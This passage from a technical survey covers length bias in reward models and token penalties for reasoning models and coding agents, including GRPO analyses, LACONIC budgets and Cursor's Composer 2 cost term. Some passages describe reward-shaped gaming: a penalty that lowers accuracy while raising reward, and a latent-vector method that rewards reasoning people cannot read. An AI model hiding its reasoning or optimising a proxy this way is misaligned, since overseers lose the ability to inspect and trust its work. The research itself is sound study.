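| Qwen, trained with DPO | Corrected | 174 tokens | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| Gemma, trained with DPO | Ordinary | 267 tokens | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma, trained with DPO | Corrected | 189 tokens | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen, best of eight | Ordinary | 148 tokens | 73.8% | 68.3% |
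| Qwen, best of eight | Corrected | 125 tokens | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, best of eight | Ordinary | 179 tokens | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemma, best of eight | Corrected | 123 tokens | 67.8% | 66.7% |

The trained policies wrote about 30% less with no sign of lower quality. It is less certain that quality improved. The benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of nearly two points, so only the Qwen policy's gain is much larger than the noise. Both policies also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Qwen rose from 4.44 to 4.82 out of 10, and Gemma rose from 3.53 to 3.99.

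A reward model could lower the correlation between reward and length across a batch of different prompts by giving lower scores to every answer to questions that need long ones, without changing which answer wins. That can't be the main explanation here, because accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter changed so much, but it is still a reason to measure length effects within each prompt.

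### Rating verbosity separately

A developer can ask raters about length directly instead of inferring its effect from their overall choices. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators gave only an overall preference, as Wang and colleagues describe, so any opinion they had about length is mixed in with their other judgments.

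A reward model trained on separate scores can predict each of them, and the developer then combines the predictions:

reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × correctness + … − v × verbosity

The weight v sets how much of the other qualities the developer will give up for a less wordy answer. Suppose two answers differ only in helpfulness and verbosity, and helpfulness has a weight of 1. Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, while answer B scores 3 and 1. A's reward is 4 − 3v and B's is 3 − v, so A has the higher reward if v is below 0.5 and B does if v is above 0.5. The developer can change v later without collecting new ratings.

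Setting v to zero doesn't make the reward neutral about length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the HelpSteer scores are correlated with one another, and a rater impressed by a long answer may already have given it an extra point for helpfulness. To remove this bias, a developer could use the padding test described earlier to find the v at which the combined reward stops favouring the padded copies. If the reward should also account for the computing that longer answers use, the developer would need a higher v, based on how much quality users would give up to save the tokens.

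Verbosity scores are an awkward basis for penalizing computing cost, though, because they measure detail relative to what the prompt asks for. A requested 2,000-token report may score low on verbosity and still take ten times as much computing as a rambling 200-token reply. A token count is a better basis for the penalty, although verbosity scores are better for finding text that nobody needed. Neither a verbosity score nor a count of visible tokens covers hidden reasoning.

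### Correcting the judge

Many of these experiments use a language model as the judge, and a judge that favors long responses can make a useful length correction look harmful. Suppose a new policy is better than the old one by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale and its responses are 300 tokens shorter. If the judge adds 0.002 per token regardless of quality, the new policy loses 0.6 for being shorter and wins 43% of comparisons instead of 57%.

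Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 version of the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used, is meant to undo this. A judge, usually GPT-4, compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The benchmark's developers fit a regression that includes the difference in length, as in Arena's style control, then drop the length term and recalculate the win rate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that the correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate with verbose answers and brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. The correction changes only the evaluation, so a model that scores well may be just as wordy as before.

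The ordinary and length-controlled win rates sometimes move in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues tried a simple length penalty on the Qwen policy, the ordinary rate rose from 61.7% to 62.9% while the length-controlled rate fell from 58.6% to 57.7%. Both changes are within the noise, but a developer who looked at only one rate could conclude that the penalty helped or that it hurt, depending on which rate they chose.

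Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, controlled for length more directly. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference from its own range. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models whose answers had grown by 39% to 45% under DPO. When the references were matched for length, the win-rate gain that DPO appeared to produce fell from 4.7 points to 3.2 for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest. Most of the gain remained, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of references differed in more than length.

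How much to correct for length also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested model judges on pairs in which the longer answer added only filler, and on pairs in which the shorter answer had lost some content. Three judges favoured the filler, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 where zero means no preference, but still usually picked the complete answer. Claude slightly preferred the answer without filler, scoring −0.12, and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. A correction estimated for one judge could therefore be too strong for another, or have the wrong sign.

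### When length carries information

The main objection to these corrections, as with arena votes, is that longer answers often contain more information. Hu and colleagues divide an answer's perceived quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it as conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader couldn't have predicted from the question, and find that it grows with word count.

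They tested the division by changing one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the GPT-4 judge preferred the original, so it wasn't simply favoring longer answers. Answers with bias, contradictions or bad logic also lost to ordinary answers with about the same information mass. When they asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

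A reply can contain more information than people want. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a reply of several hundred words, while people preferred a shorter one. Entropy measures how much new material a reply contains, which may be very different from how much of it is useful.

Hu and colleagues also had people compare answers, and they argue from the results that length-controlled AlpacaEval overcorrects for length. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three instructions.

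| Instruction | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The uncorrected judge came much closer to people's choices than the length-controlled rate did, but if length misleads people too, a correction that works should disagree with them. The last column is a fairer test, because it records what people chose when length could hardly influence them. The length-controlled rate does fairly well on this test for the first two instructions, missing by 5.6 and 1.9 points. It misses by 9.5 points on the third, where the answers were both longer and better, and the regression apparently attributed some of the improvement to length.

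Zhao and colleagues have a similar doubt about their own method. They train the reward model towards zero correlation with length, but question whether people's true preferences have zero correlation, since thorough explanations take more words and users sometimes ask for them. If quality really rises by an average of v per token, removing the correlation removes v along with the bias b. A developer who meant only to remove the bias has then also penalized each token by v, an amount that nobody chose and that doesn't depend on the computing needed to produce the token.

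Bu and colleagues found a drawback of this kind in 2025, in experiments that Lamparth and colleagues cite. They tested length-balanced training data and a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Both methods reduced the correlation with length, but they also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues' own method adjusts the correction to each prompt, which is sensible because a request for a full explanation needs a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city.

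### Corrections that pass their own tests

In 2026 Fein and colleagues proposed a correction for length bias that doesn't require retraining the reward model. They ran concise and padded versions of correct mathematics solutions through the model and took the average difference in its internal activations as a direction representing length. They subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model computed its score. In best-of-64 selection on general prompts, with a direction estimated from similar prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of five reward models. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy with the corrected scores.

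Fein and Lamparth worked together on this method and on the strongest critique of such methods. For the critique, Lamparth and colleagues retested an earlier correction, which subtracts the typical score of similarly long answers from each answer's score. The correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. Within individual prompts, however, all four recent reward models ended up scoring longer answers lower, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. For one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

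They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell a good correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. The proof uses a simple case. A reward adds together an answer's length, its confidence and its true quality, and the correction removes length. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, then removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

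change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when two features tend to rise together in the starting model's answers. The correction lowers quality if that model's longer answers are usually better, and raises it if they usually ramble. Scores on a fixed test set are the same in either case, so testers have to train a model or select answers using the corrected reward and then examine the results.

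The second formula fits the experiment described earlier, in which a length penalty made a small model more confident and less accurate on factual questions. A model that writes more when it is unsure has a negative covariance between length and confidence, so discouraging length makes it sound more confident. However, that experiment is better evidence about penalizing length itself than about correcting a reward model's length bias. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens from a reward model that already had little length bias, so most of the penalty fell on useful text.

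Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for length and other biases. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, either in the original results or in retests. For another twelve, studies reported better policies but didn't check enough other traits to rule out a new bias. Studies of the rest didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

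## Penalising tokens when training reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often in thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers train this behaviour mainly with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, consider human ratings effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to multi-step reasoning. Since automatic checks involve no raters, a rater preference for long answers can't be the main reason that reasoning runs long.

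A correctness reward omits computing cost, as a cost-blind rating does, so training favours further checking even if it makes the model only slightly more likely to be right. But developers can count every token while the model runs and subtract a penalty for them from the reward. Unlike the corrections for visible length, this penalty covers hidden reasoning.

### How group comparisons treat length

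Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, which effectively divides the advantage by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, training discourages the longer one only a quarter as strongly. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. Training also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, so the bias towards length is worst on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

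The 2025 paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a modified version of the method, criticised this. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that Dr. GRPO drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation to address biases that can make failed attempts grow longer.

Even so, training on correctness alone doesn't always lengthen reasoning. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to DeepScaleR, a small open model that already reasoned at length, and limited answers to about 4,000 tokens during training. Its mean answer length on four mathematics tests fell from 5,176 tokens to 3,484, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.4%. An answer that hits the limit usually lacks a final result and gets no reward, so the limit acts as a crude penalty on length.

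### Charging only correct answers

The basic token penalty, as Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe it, applies only to correct answers:

reward = 1 − g|o| if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here |o| is the number of tokens and g is the price of each one. Suppose g is 0.0001 and a group of four contains correct answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and two wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.375. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

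| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 |

Training encourages both correct answers, but the short one more. If all four answers are correct, two at each length, the mean rises to 0.75. The short answers then get an advantage of 0.15 and the long ones −0.15, so training discourages the long answers even though they are correct.

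Dividing by the standard deviation makes this pressure much stronger. In the all-correct group the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages become 1 and −1. If the developer cuts the token penalty to a hundredth of its value, the rewards differ by only 0.003, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so the advantages are still 1 and −1. Once a model solves a problem every time, lowering the penalty barely weakens the pressure to be brief. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lower penalty produces a smaller advantage.

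### A penalty that failed and one that worked

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a penalty of 0.005 per token to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. After 50 training steps, its mean output length on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had fallen from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%.

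Unlike the basic reward, this one applied the token penalty to wrong answers too. The last two columns of the table show the average reward under each rule, estimated from the published accuracies and lengths by assuming that right and wrong answers were equally long.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Mean length | Reward, all answers charged | Reward, only correct answers charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
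| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 tokens | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 tokens | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 tokens | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The average reward rose as accuracy fell, so the training was working as designed. At 0.005 per token, the penalty for 200 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer, and the original model's typical solution incurred a penalty of 39% of that reward. The penalty applied to every answer, so shortening wrong answers also raised the average reward. If it had applied only to correct answers, the same loss of accuracy would have lowered the average reward.

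Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had much better results with a penalty that depends on what each part of the reasoning contributes:

1. They split the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens.
2. After each step, they measure how probable the model now considers the correct answer. A step that raises this probability above its previous high earns a reward.
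3. If a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer in its group, they set a total penalty equal to the excess as a fraction of that median.
4. They divide the penalty among the steps, giving each a share proportional to e^(−gain/τ), where gain is the step's change in log-probability and τ controls how uneven the shares are.

If a correct answer has 1,500 tokens and the median is 1,000, the total penalty is 0.5. If that answer has three steps with gains of 0, 0 and 1, and τ is 1, each of the first two steps gets a penalty of about 0.21, and the useful third step gets 0.08.

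They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its much larger R1 model. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 tokens |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 tokens |
| Penalty on the whole answer, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 tokens |
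| Same fixed penalty for every step | 49.1% | 2,250 tokens |
| Penalty for excess length, spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 tokens |
| Penalty for excess length, weighted by step | 53.4% | 3,486 tokens |

Weighting the penalty by step cut the mean length to 3,486 tokens, from 4,676 for a model trained with an evenly spread penalty, at equal accuracy. That is a saving of 25% over the evenly penalised model and 64% over the untrained model. Most of the accuracy gain over the untrained model doesn't depend on the penalty, since training without one raised accuracy to 52.5%.

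The size of the penalty is one likely reason for the different outcomes. Xie and colleagues penalised length from the first token, while Li and colleagues applied no penalty up to the median length and none to wrong answers. They also gave the step rewards, which included the penalty, a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for correctness.

The models and tasks also differed in how many tokens could be cut without losing necessary work. A 78-token solution to a school problem is little more than arithmetic, so removing 49 tokens probably removes some of the calculation. The Qwen model used nearly 10,000 tokens on average, mostly on competition problems, and only 4% of its steps produced a gain above 0.5. It could skip thousands of tokens of repeated checking and still do the necessary work. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered.

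### Penalties that vary with difficulty

Peng and colleagues trace the failures of simple penalties to two flaws. The first, which they call dilution, concerns the length against which GRPO judges an answer. With the basic reward, the advantage of a correct answer before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − p) − g(|o| − pL)

where p is the share of the group that is correct and L is the average length of the correct answers. In the earlier group of four, p is 0.5 and L is 2,500, so the formula compares each correct answer with a length of 1,250 tokens. Peng and colleagues argue that it should use 2,500, and that the lower figure penalises correct answers too much.

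Using 2,500 would raise the two correct answers' advantages from 0.525 and 0.225 to 0.65 and 0.35. The gap between them stays at 0.3, so dilution doesn't change how strongly training favours the short correct answer over the long one. It does reduce the advantage of both correct answers, which is a separate drawback.

The results don't fit the idea of excessive penalties very well either. When Peng and colleagues put wrong answers back into the comparison, their model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of harder problems, grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.2% before and 86.5% after. They say the longer solutions arise because dilution weakens the length signal, which is hard to reconcile with penalising correct answers too much.

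The second flaw is that one price applies to every problem. A hard problem may need a long solution, which the penalty makes less rewarding, while the same price may be too low to remove repetition from easy solutions. Their remedy separates correctness from length:

advantage = accuracy advantage − β × p × (length score − mean length score of the other correct answers)

The length score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the average length of correct answers. β sets the overall strength of the penalty. Wrong answers get no length term. Because p is the share of correct answers, the penalty is weaker on problems the model rarely solves.

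In the group of four, the correct answers are one standard deviation below and above the average length, which gives them length scores of 0.27 and 0.73. With β at 0.2, the length term adds about 0.05 to the short answer's advantage and subtracts the same from the long one's. Correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens would also score 0.27 and 0.73 if they were one standard deviation below and above their group's average. Saving 100 tokens can therefore raise the reward as much as saving 3,000, so the penalty isn't proportional to the computation used.

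Peng and colleagues tested it on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used. GSM8K is the easiest of their four tests, and AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, is the hardest.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% (1,683 tokens) | 21.9% (12,158) | 65.0% (6,612) |
| Correctness only | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) | 68.1% (6,061) |
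| Fixed penalty | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) | 64.6% (4,747) |
| Penalty scaled by difficulty | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) | 68.5% (4,908) |

The model trained with the scaled penalty used about a fifth fewer tokens than the model trained on correctness alone, with no loss of average accuracy. In a separate test, removing the scaling lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one and a half problems.

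But the fixed penalty hurt accuracy most on the easiest test. It cut GSM8K solutions to 421 tokens and left accuracy nine points lower than correctness-only training did. On DeepScaleR it cut them to 224 tokens, and accuracy fell from 86.9% before training to 77.2%. A penalty that was too lenient on easy problems would have had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the pressure to shorten solutions strong on problems the model always solves, however small the penalty.

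Scaling the penalty by difficulty also makes it weakest on the problems where the model uses the most computation. After training, a typical AIME solution still took eight times as many tokens as a GSM8K solution. A developer who wanted the reward to reflect computing cost would apply the same penalty per token to every problem, so that longer solutions to hard problems would be worthwhile only if they produced enough correct answers to outweigh it. The weaker penalty makes more sense as a way to protect learning, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and the policy needs to learn from them.

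### Setting a budget instead of a price

Developers can fix the penalty per token and see how long the answers become, or they can set a budget for the average answer length and adjust the penalty to meet it. A fixed penalty suits a developer who pays by the token, while a budget suits one with a fixed number of servers. If the problems get harder, answers can lengthen under a fixed penalty, but under a budget the penalty rises to hold the average down.

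LACONIC implements a budget. Its goal is to maximise the average reward subject to

average length ≤ B

where B is the budget in tokens. The standard way to enforce such a limit is to subtract a cost from the reward and multiply it by an adjustable number λ. Liu and colleagues charge only for tokens above the budget:

reward = task reward − λ × max((length − B) / B, 0)

After each batch of answers, they update the multiplier:

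new λ = λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

η controls how fast λ changes, and λ stays between zero and a ceiling. If B is 2,000 and η is 0.01, a batch averaging 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.005, and one averaging 1,500 lowers it by 0.0025. When λ reaches zero, the training is ordinary GRPO again.

With λ at 0.1, a correct answer scores 1 at any length up to 2,000 tokens and 0.9 at 4,000. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.1. The penalty is 0.00005 per token above the budget, so 1,000 extra tokens are worthwhile if they make a correct answer at least five percentage points more likely. The ceiling on λ keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one.

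Leaving tokens below the budget unpenalised is important for stable training. The textbook version applies the penalty λ × (length − B) / B even when it is negative, so the reward keeps rising as an answer gets shorter. Liu and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens. The average length collapsed to under ten tokens and accuracy fell from about 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and finished with nearly the same accuracy as under LACONIC, but stopping the run during the collapse would have produced a useless model. Leaving these tokens unpenalised also has a drawback. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the reward doesn't distinguish a 500-token answer from a 1,900-token one, so answers to easy problems may stay longer than necessary.

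The table gives LACONIC's results with DeepScaleR. The averages cover four mathematics tests, two of which also have their own columns.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% (5,176 tokens) | 38.8% (8,140) | 85.9% (3,019) |
| GRPO, no budget | 48.4% (3,484) | 29.6% (6,122) | 85.3% (1,767) |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% (2,462) | 34.8% (3,976) | 85.6% (1,556) |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.1% (2,410) | 31.2% (3,803) | 84.8% (1,516) |
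| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% (2,119) | 29.6% (3,458) | 84.4% (1,353) |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% (1,643) | 28.1% (2,665) | 83.8% (1,049) |

Cutting the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 reduced token use by a third and lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on AIME and 1.9 on MATH, so the tighter budget mostly hurt accuracy on hard problems.

The mean test length exceeded the budget at every setting because the budget limits only the average during training. The tests had a different mix of problems and allowed answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training. A developer who promises customers an average of 1,000 tokens therefore can't rely on a training budget of 1,000.

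The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens gave shorter and more accurate answers than the one trained without a budget. A constraint can't raise the highest reward a policy can earn, so the gain must come from how training proceeded or from chance. The budget may have helped the model finish more answers before the 4,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues also fixed the penalty λ at three values, keeping the budget at 1,000 tokens and using the same model and tests. As λ rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and then 0.05, mean length fell from 3,396 tokens to 2,897 and 1,528, and accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.6% and 41.5%. This isolates the effect of the penalty's size, unlike the comparison between Xie and colleagues' model and Li and colleagues' model. The self-adjusting version was more accurate than the largest fixed penalty at a similar length, scoring 47.1% at 1,643 tokens.

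They also prove that, under ideal conditions, penalising only the tokens over a budget B lowers the success rate by at most B divided by the maximum answer length. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the success rate could still fall by 37.5 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence that the method works at these settings.

### Training a model to follow a stated budget

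LACONIC builds one budget into the model. Other methods state a budget in the prompt and train the model to follow it, so that users can change it without retraining. One such method is L1, published in 2025 by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck. One version of L1 is trained to match the budget exactly, and another is trained to stay within it.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, aiming for an exact length wasted tokens on easy problems. The exact version of L1 averaged 3,734 to 4,138 tokens on all four tests, which halved DeepScaleR's usual length on AIME but made its MATH solutions longer than before training. The maximum version varied more, from 1,701 to 2,979 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 51.1% in the original model to 44.6% in the exact version and 45.4% in the maximum version. Li and colleagues found a similar loss in a 7-billion-parameter model, where both versions cut length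 by about 60% and lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 59.0%.

BudgetThinker, another 2025 method, inserts special tokens as the model writes to signal how much of the budget remains, according to Lamb and colleagues.

Lamb and colleagues extended stated budgets to agents, which have to divide a budget among many turns. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. In AppWorld, the budgets limited tokens, calls to the apps' programming interfaces, or turns. The prompt included the total budget and the amount left at every turn.

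Untrained models often failed to complete tasks within a stated budget. With 36 turns available, the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training on success alone helped, but the agents then used about the same amount whatever the budget.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, including one that rewarded only success. Three simple ones show why it matters how an objective treats going over budget. Suppose the budget is 10 turns, one attempt would succeed after 12, and another fails after 8. The last column gives each method's average gap in success within budget from the best method at each budget, across all eight experiments.

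| Rule | Success after 12 turns | Failure after 8 turns | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at the budget | Cut off, earns 0 | 0 | 7.6 points |
| Let it finish, but give no reward | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Let it finish, then give −1 | −1 | 0 | 6.0 points |

The first two rules assign the same rewards, yet agents learned more under the second. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the turns after the budget runs out, which remain in the training data under the second rule and can receive a negative advantage. The third rule ranks a failure within budget above a success that exceeds it. Agents trained under this rule usually kept to their budgets best, but completed fewer tasks within budget than agents trained under the second. The third rule might suit a developer who cannot stop an agent that exceeds its budget.

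A rule with two penalties had the smallest average gap, 2.9 points. The first penalty has a multiplier for each budget that adjusts automatically, rising when agents exceed that budget too often. The second grows with the size of the excess. Neither can subtract more than 0.5. A linear penalty that starts from zero at the budget, and so barely penalises small excesses, did worst, with a gap of 14 points.

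The agents also learned to fit more into each turn. With ten turns, several of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 interface calls per turn, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 turns. The agent trained on success alone made about one. The prompt had suggested combining calls, so this was a legitimate way to save turns, though not calls. Each budget-trained agent had a budget for only one resource. A developer who pays for both tokens and tool calls would have to limit or price them together.

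### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

The budget-trained agents kept much of their advantage with new budgets and new tasks. When Lamb and colleagues tested them on AppWorld with budgets not seen in training, the better ones still succeeded within budget more often than the agent trained on success alone. With turn budgets, the advantage generally carried over to harder tasks involving new apps and to ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks where agents also act by writing Python code, as they do on AppWorld.

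Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on mathematics alone, then tested it on three sets of questions from other subjects. Average accuracy was 31.7% with LACONIC and 32.3% with ordinary GRPO, while mean length was 1,196 tokens with LACONIC and 2,125 with GRPO. The small difference in accuracy is only partly reassuring, because both models scored close to guessing on two of the sets and so had little accuracy to lose. They scored 25% on law-school admission questions and under 29% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is more informative. Accuracy there was 43% with either method, and LACONIC used 497 tokens instead of 719.

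Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, use a small classifier to label each passage of reasoning as setting up the problem, carrying out a calculation or revising the approach. They reduce an existing length penalty by up to 10% for passages that set up the problem and increase it by 10% for passages that repeat a sentence. They find that the token savings may not carry over to science questions.

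Across six tests, this cut the mean length by 3.1% compared with a baseline trained with the same length penalty but without these adjustments, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, while accuracy stayed at 62.1%. On GPQA, however, the new version saved only five tokens per answer and scored 32.7% instead of 34.1%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 0.5, so the method may not have harmed accuracy on science questions.

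The failed penalty reduced accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. The accuracy of Xie and colleagues' Llama model fell from 97.8% to 83.9% on MultiArith, which overlapped with its earlier training data, and from 15.3% to 8.1% on GSM-Hard, which did not.

### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

Shorter reasoning can be easier to read if training removes repetition. Chen and colleagues compare two correct solutions to the same olympiad problem, one of 9,559 tokens and one of 2,754 tokens from their own method. The longer solution swaps two variables by mistake and returns to the resulting contradiction several times before correcting the swap. The shorter one keeps the variables straight, checks all six candidate pairs and picks the largest result, so a reader can still verify the answer.

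The difference was usually smaller than this pair suggests. Over 16 attempts at the same problem, the two models averaged 7,685 and 6,692 tokens. Chen and colleagues offer the solutions as an example, and nobody tested whether readers found one easier to follow. Accuracy and token counts don't measure that, because a model could save tokens by dropping explanations that it doesn't need but a reader does.

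A token penalty can also reward a model for making its reasoning unreadable. Xie and colleagues' main method lets a model replace short stretches of its working with vectors, lists of numbers that it processes directly. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with each written reasoning token, but not with the vectors. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the method cut written reasoning by 58% and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and answers took less time to generate. But people can't read the vectors, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes intermediate reasoning less visible.

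## The cost term in Cursor's Composer 2 coding agent

The penalties tried on mathematics problems mostly count the tokens a model writes. A coding agent also runs tools and reads their output, often for dozens of turns, so its developer has to decide what else to penalise. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, March 2026) gives the formula for an effort penalty that Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, used to train its coding model, Composer 2.

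### What a coding agent spends

A coding agent starts with a request, such as a bug report, and a copy of the codebase. On each turn the model thinks and then makes one or more tool calls, for example to read a file, edit it, run a command or search the web. The output is added to the model's context, which is the text it has to process, and the next turn begins. When the work is done, the model writes a final message.

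Cursor's penalty combines six quantities, each with its own weight: thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

Each turn takes a lot of computing because the model rereads the whole accumulated context. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model rereads 1.77 million tokens over 60 turns, although those turns added only 60,000. If it makes the same tool calls two at a time and finishes in 30 turns, it rereads 870,000.

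Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, measured this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model used an average of 4.5 million tokens per issue over 69 turns, and 99.6% of those tokens were input. Providers can cache processed input and reuse it cheaply. The paper's cost estimate weights new input at 1, cached input at 0.1 and output at 4. At those rates, output made up only about 9% of the cost.

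Penalizing only the tokens the model writes would therefore miss most of the computing cost. Cursor doesn't list rereading separately, but additional turns and tool output both increase it.

The list also omits the computer the agent works on. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许有阳 [Xu Youyang], 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, created more than 51 million temporary computing environments while training and testing its Kimi K3 model. These environments could spend up to 98% of their lifetime waiting for the model, so Moonshot suspended them during the wait to free their processors and memory.

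### A penalty that flattens out

Cursor adds up the six weighted quantities to get a single number, x, and applies the penalty

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q control the penalty curve. When q is 0, every unit of effort adds the same penalty. When q is between 0 and 1, each extra unit still adds to the penalty, but less than the last. As q approaches 1, the curve approaches a logarithm. At effort x, the penalty rises at a rate of (1 + kx)^(−q).

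Cursor doesn't state the values it used, so the table uses invented settings of k = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Effort, x | Penalty, C(x) | Rate for further effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 120 | 20 | 0.09 |

If an agent uses 8 units on a task it could finish in 3, the five wasted units add 2 to the penalty. On a task that needs 99 units, it would have to waste 21 to add the same amount. Cursor wants the agent to solve easy requests quickly and think longer on hard ones. It argues that people feel extra effort more when a task needs only a few tool calls.

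The formula doesn't account for difficulty. It also penalises an agent's first few units at the high rate on a hard task, but it does the same for every other attempt at that task, so those units don't affect which attempt training favours.

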